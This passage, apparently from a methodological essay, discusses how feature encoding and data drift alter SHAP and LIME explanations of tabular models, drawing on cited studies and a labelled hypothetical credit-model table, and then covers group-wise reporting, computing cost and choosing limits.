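A seemingly harmless change of encoding, such as recording age in ranges instead of years, can alter an explanation a lot. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income model fixed and sorted ages into 12 ranges. For one person, the SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank dropped from first to fifth. In a model of public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. A company could use such changes to hide a model's reliance on age or race.

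Hwang, Bell and colleagues report that age could move by as many as 20 places in the attribution ranking for the income data. The data has only eight features, so the ranking must have counted each category's column separately. A stress test should add up the attributions of a feature's columns before ranking it, or the number of categories will affect the result.

Their comparison does not show how much the explanations would have changed if the explainer had only been rerun. Parv Patel added this control in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel froze a random forest trained on Adult, grouped ages into ranges, and explained the same 120 people with Kernel SHAP and LIME. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that grouping changed the attribution of age as much as rerunning the explainer on the original data did.

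| Age ranges of equal width | Kernel SHAP: change relative to a rerun | LIME: change relative to a rerun | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |

SHAP's change was larger than its rerun variation in all six tests, including the three further tests with equally filled ranges, while LIME's was larger in only two. Without the rerun control, LIME's smaller changes would have looked like effects of the encoding, although a user could not have told them apart from the variation in an ordinary rerun.

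The ratios for SHAP may be higher than they would be in everyday use. Patel apparently kept the same 40 reference rows in every rerun and varied only the sampled subsets of features. Redrawing such a small reference sample would probably have made the results vary considerably more between reruns.

Patel also found that the top three features stayed the same for the typical person in every test. Yet with five equal ranges, 73% of people had an unusually large change in the SHAP attribution of age while their predicted class stayed the same. A change counted as unusually large if it was larger than 95% of the changes between reruns. A test that compared only the top three features would have missed this.

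The change is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. Kernel SHAP builds artificial rows by copying each column from either the applicant or a reference row, so rounding ages before or after the copying gives the same result. Patel proves that grouping ages is therefore equivalent to explaining an applicant with a rounded age against reference rows with rounded ages. In the protocol's terms, an encoding change alters both the row and the reference data.

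### Reporting results by group

For each arm, the tester should report signed average attributions, mean absolute attributions, ranks, fidelity and, where valid outcomes exist, accuracy. Fidelity cannot substitute for accuracy. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, the frozen forest's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well it finds rare frauds, fell by 46% between the first and last windows, while fidelity fell by 9%.

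All of these results need a breakdown by group, because an overall score can hide a poor fit for one group. In *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for simple changes that would make a low-income population resemble a high-income one. The solution with the best overall score closed 87% of the distance between the populations, but only 73.6% of the distance for women. It also changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people, which is implausible as a real shift. When they optimised for the group with the worst fit instead, the figure for women rose to 81.8%, while the overall figure fell only to 86.6%.

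Käsbohrer and colleagues apply the same principle to explanations. They compare each person with several plausible near neighbours, measure how much the SHAP values differ, and report the results by group for four datasets used in fairness research.

The results also need uncertainty intervals. Patel calculated these by repeatedly resampling applicants, keeping all of each applicant's runs together, because five explanations of one applicant are still evidence about only one applicant. When the test includes retraining, the intervals should also cover variation between models. *RoSHAP* (2026) uses resampling to estimate a distribution of attributions that accounts for different training splits, seeds and model fits.

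### A hypothetical credit model

Suppose a lender tests the loan model above on 10,000 applicants, 20% of whom are self-employed. The model predicts a standardised measure of repayment, and its mean squared error is 1.00. Before any shift, the self-employed have the same distribution of income and debt as everyone else. The lender keeps the model and the reference data fixed. In tests where debts rise, fall or receive noise, it simulates new repayments using the original relation of repayment to income and debt.

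The figures in this illustrative table are expected values calculated from the formulas. The ± figures give the range that would contain 95% of the differences between two samples if there were no drift. The stability index, which Sengupta and colleagues propose for population shift, is 1 when the average explanation stays the same.

| Arm | Average debt attribution, all | Average debt attribution, self-employed | Importance of debt | Error, all | Error, self-employed | Stability index |
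|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Debts rise by 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Matched noise on debt | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debts rise by 1 for the self-employed and fall by 0.25 for others | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debts of the self-employed go missing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
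| Effect of debt doubles for the self-employed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

When all debts rise by 1, debt correctly overtakes income as the most important feature, and the model predicts as well as before. The signed average distinguishes this shift from the matched noise.

When debts move in opposite directions, the overall signed average also stays at zero. Debt's importance rises a little, but only the column for the self-employed shows that debt now counts much more heavily against them.

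The last two arms cause the same loss of accuracy but need different remedies. When the debts are missing, the system fills in the average, so every self-employed applicant has a debt attribution of exactly zero. Debt can no longer appear among the reasons for refusing them, even if it is why they will struggle to repay. The explanation is faithful to the model, but the lender has to repair its data. When the effect of debt doubles, only the error changes. The lender needs repayment records to discover the problem, and then has to retrain the model.

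The stability index ranks these cases in the wrong order. Its only low score is for the general rise in debts, which did not reduce accuracy, and it gives a perfect score to both arms in which predictions for the self-employed got worse.

### Cost and limits

Computing time depends mainly on the explainer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 applicants once, so five runs would take about five days. With seven shift arms, seven noise arms and one no-drift arm, each using 500 applicants and five seeds, the lender would need 37,500 explanations. Patel reports roughly 2.5 seconds per Kernel SHAP explanation, so computing them one after another would take about 26 hours. Running them in parallel would take much less time.

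The lender can skip some of this computation because changes in the mix of groups or in the outcome relation don't alter individual attributions. The tree version of SHAP is also much faster for tree ensembles. The lender may still need to sample extra applicants from small groups, since a random sample of 500 would include only about 100 self-employed people.

Limits chosen without a no-drift arm can be meaningless. Zafar and colleagues describe a setting that requires exact agreement between feature lists, which ordinary variation could break. Hwang, Lee and colleagues derived limits from artificial random explanations. For ten features, their formula allows two explanations to differ by about 0.12 in Euclidean distance. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations computed with 100 random reference rows differed from those computed with all the training rows by an average of at most 0.01, which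 helps explain why no pair of reruns exceeded the limit. Their limit for top-three lists was so low that any difference exceeded it.

A better limit is the 95th percentile of the differences in the lender's own no-drift arm. But seven shifts, five measures and two groups make 70 comparisons, and three or four of them would exceed such a limit by chance. The lender should either correct for the number of comparisons, as Patel did, or choose a few main results before running the test.

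A change can also exceed random variation and still be too small to matter, so the lender needs a second limit based on consequences, such as the share of refused applicants whose stated reasons change. This limit depends on how much harm a changed explanation would do, so no statistical calculation can set it.

### Shifts that nobody thought of

A tester can generate only the shifts that somebody has imagined, and hardly anybody would have imagined the changes in Southampton's triage records during COVID-19. Research on medical images suggests that imagined shifts can still be informative. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They then simulated how the same patients' X-rays would look on another make, and compared the resulting change in performance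 with the change on real images from that make. The simulated and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best generic alteration, a change in sharpness. For mammograms, the simulation predicted the right direction in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the change.

These results concern accuracy on images, so they don't show that simulated shifts predict changes in explanations of tabular models. The simulator had also learned from images taken with the target scanner, so its success shows that simulating a known shift is useful but doesn't answer the objection about unknown ones.

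The held-out period reduces this problem because it includes changes that the tester did not choose. One period may be unusual, so the lender should repeat the test with several cut-off dates. Stammel and colleagues selected their real comparison images so that disease was equally common in both sets. A lender could similarly test each later period twice, once as recorded and once with its default rate matched to the earlier period's, to see how much of the change remains.

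The tester can also find the size of shift at which a conclusion changes, instead of guessing a size to test. In the loan model, debt overtakes income once debts have risen by 0.84 standard deviations. The lender can compare that figure with past changes and watch for a rise that approaches it. The tester still has to guess which kinds of shift to test. When an unexpected shift occurs, the lender can save the affected records and add them to the test for the next model.
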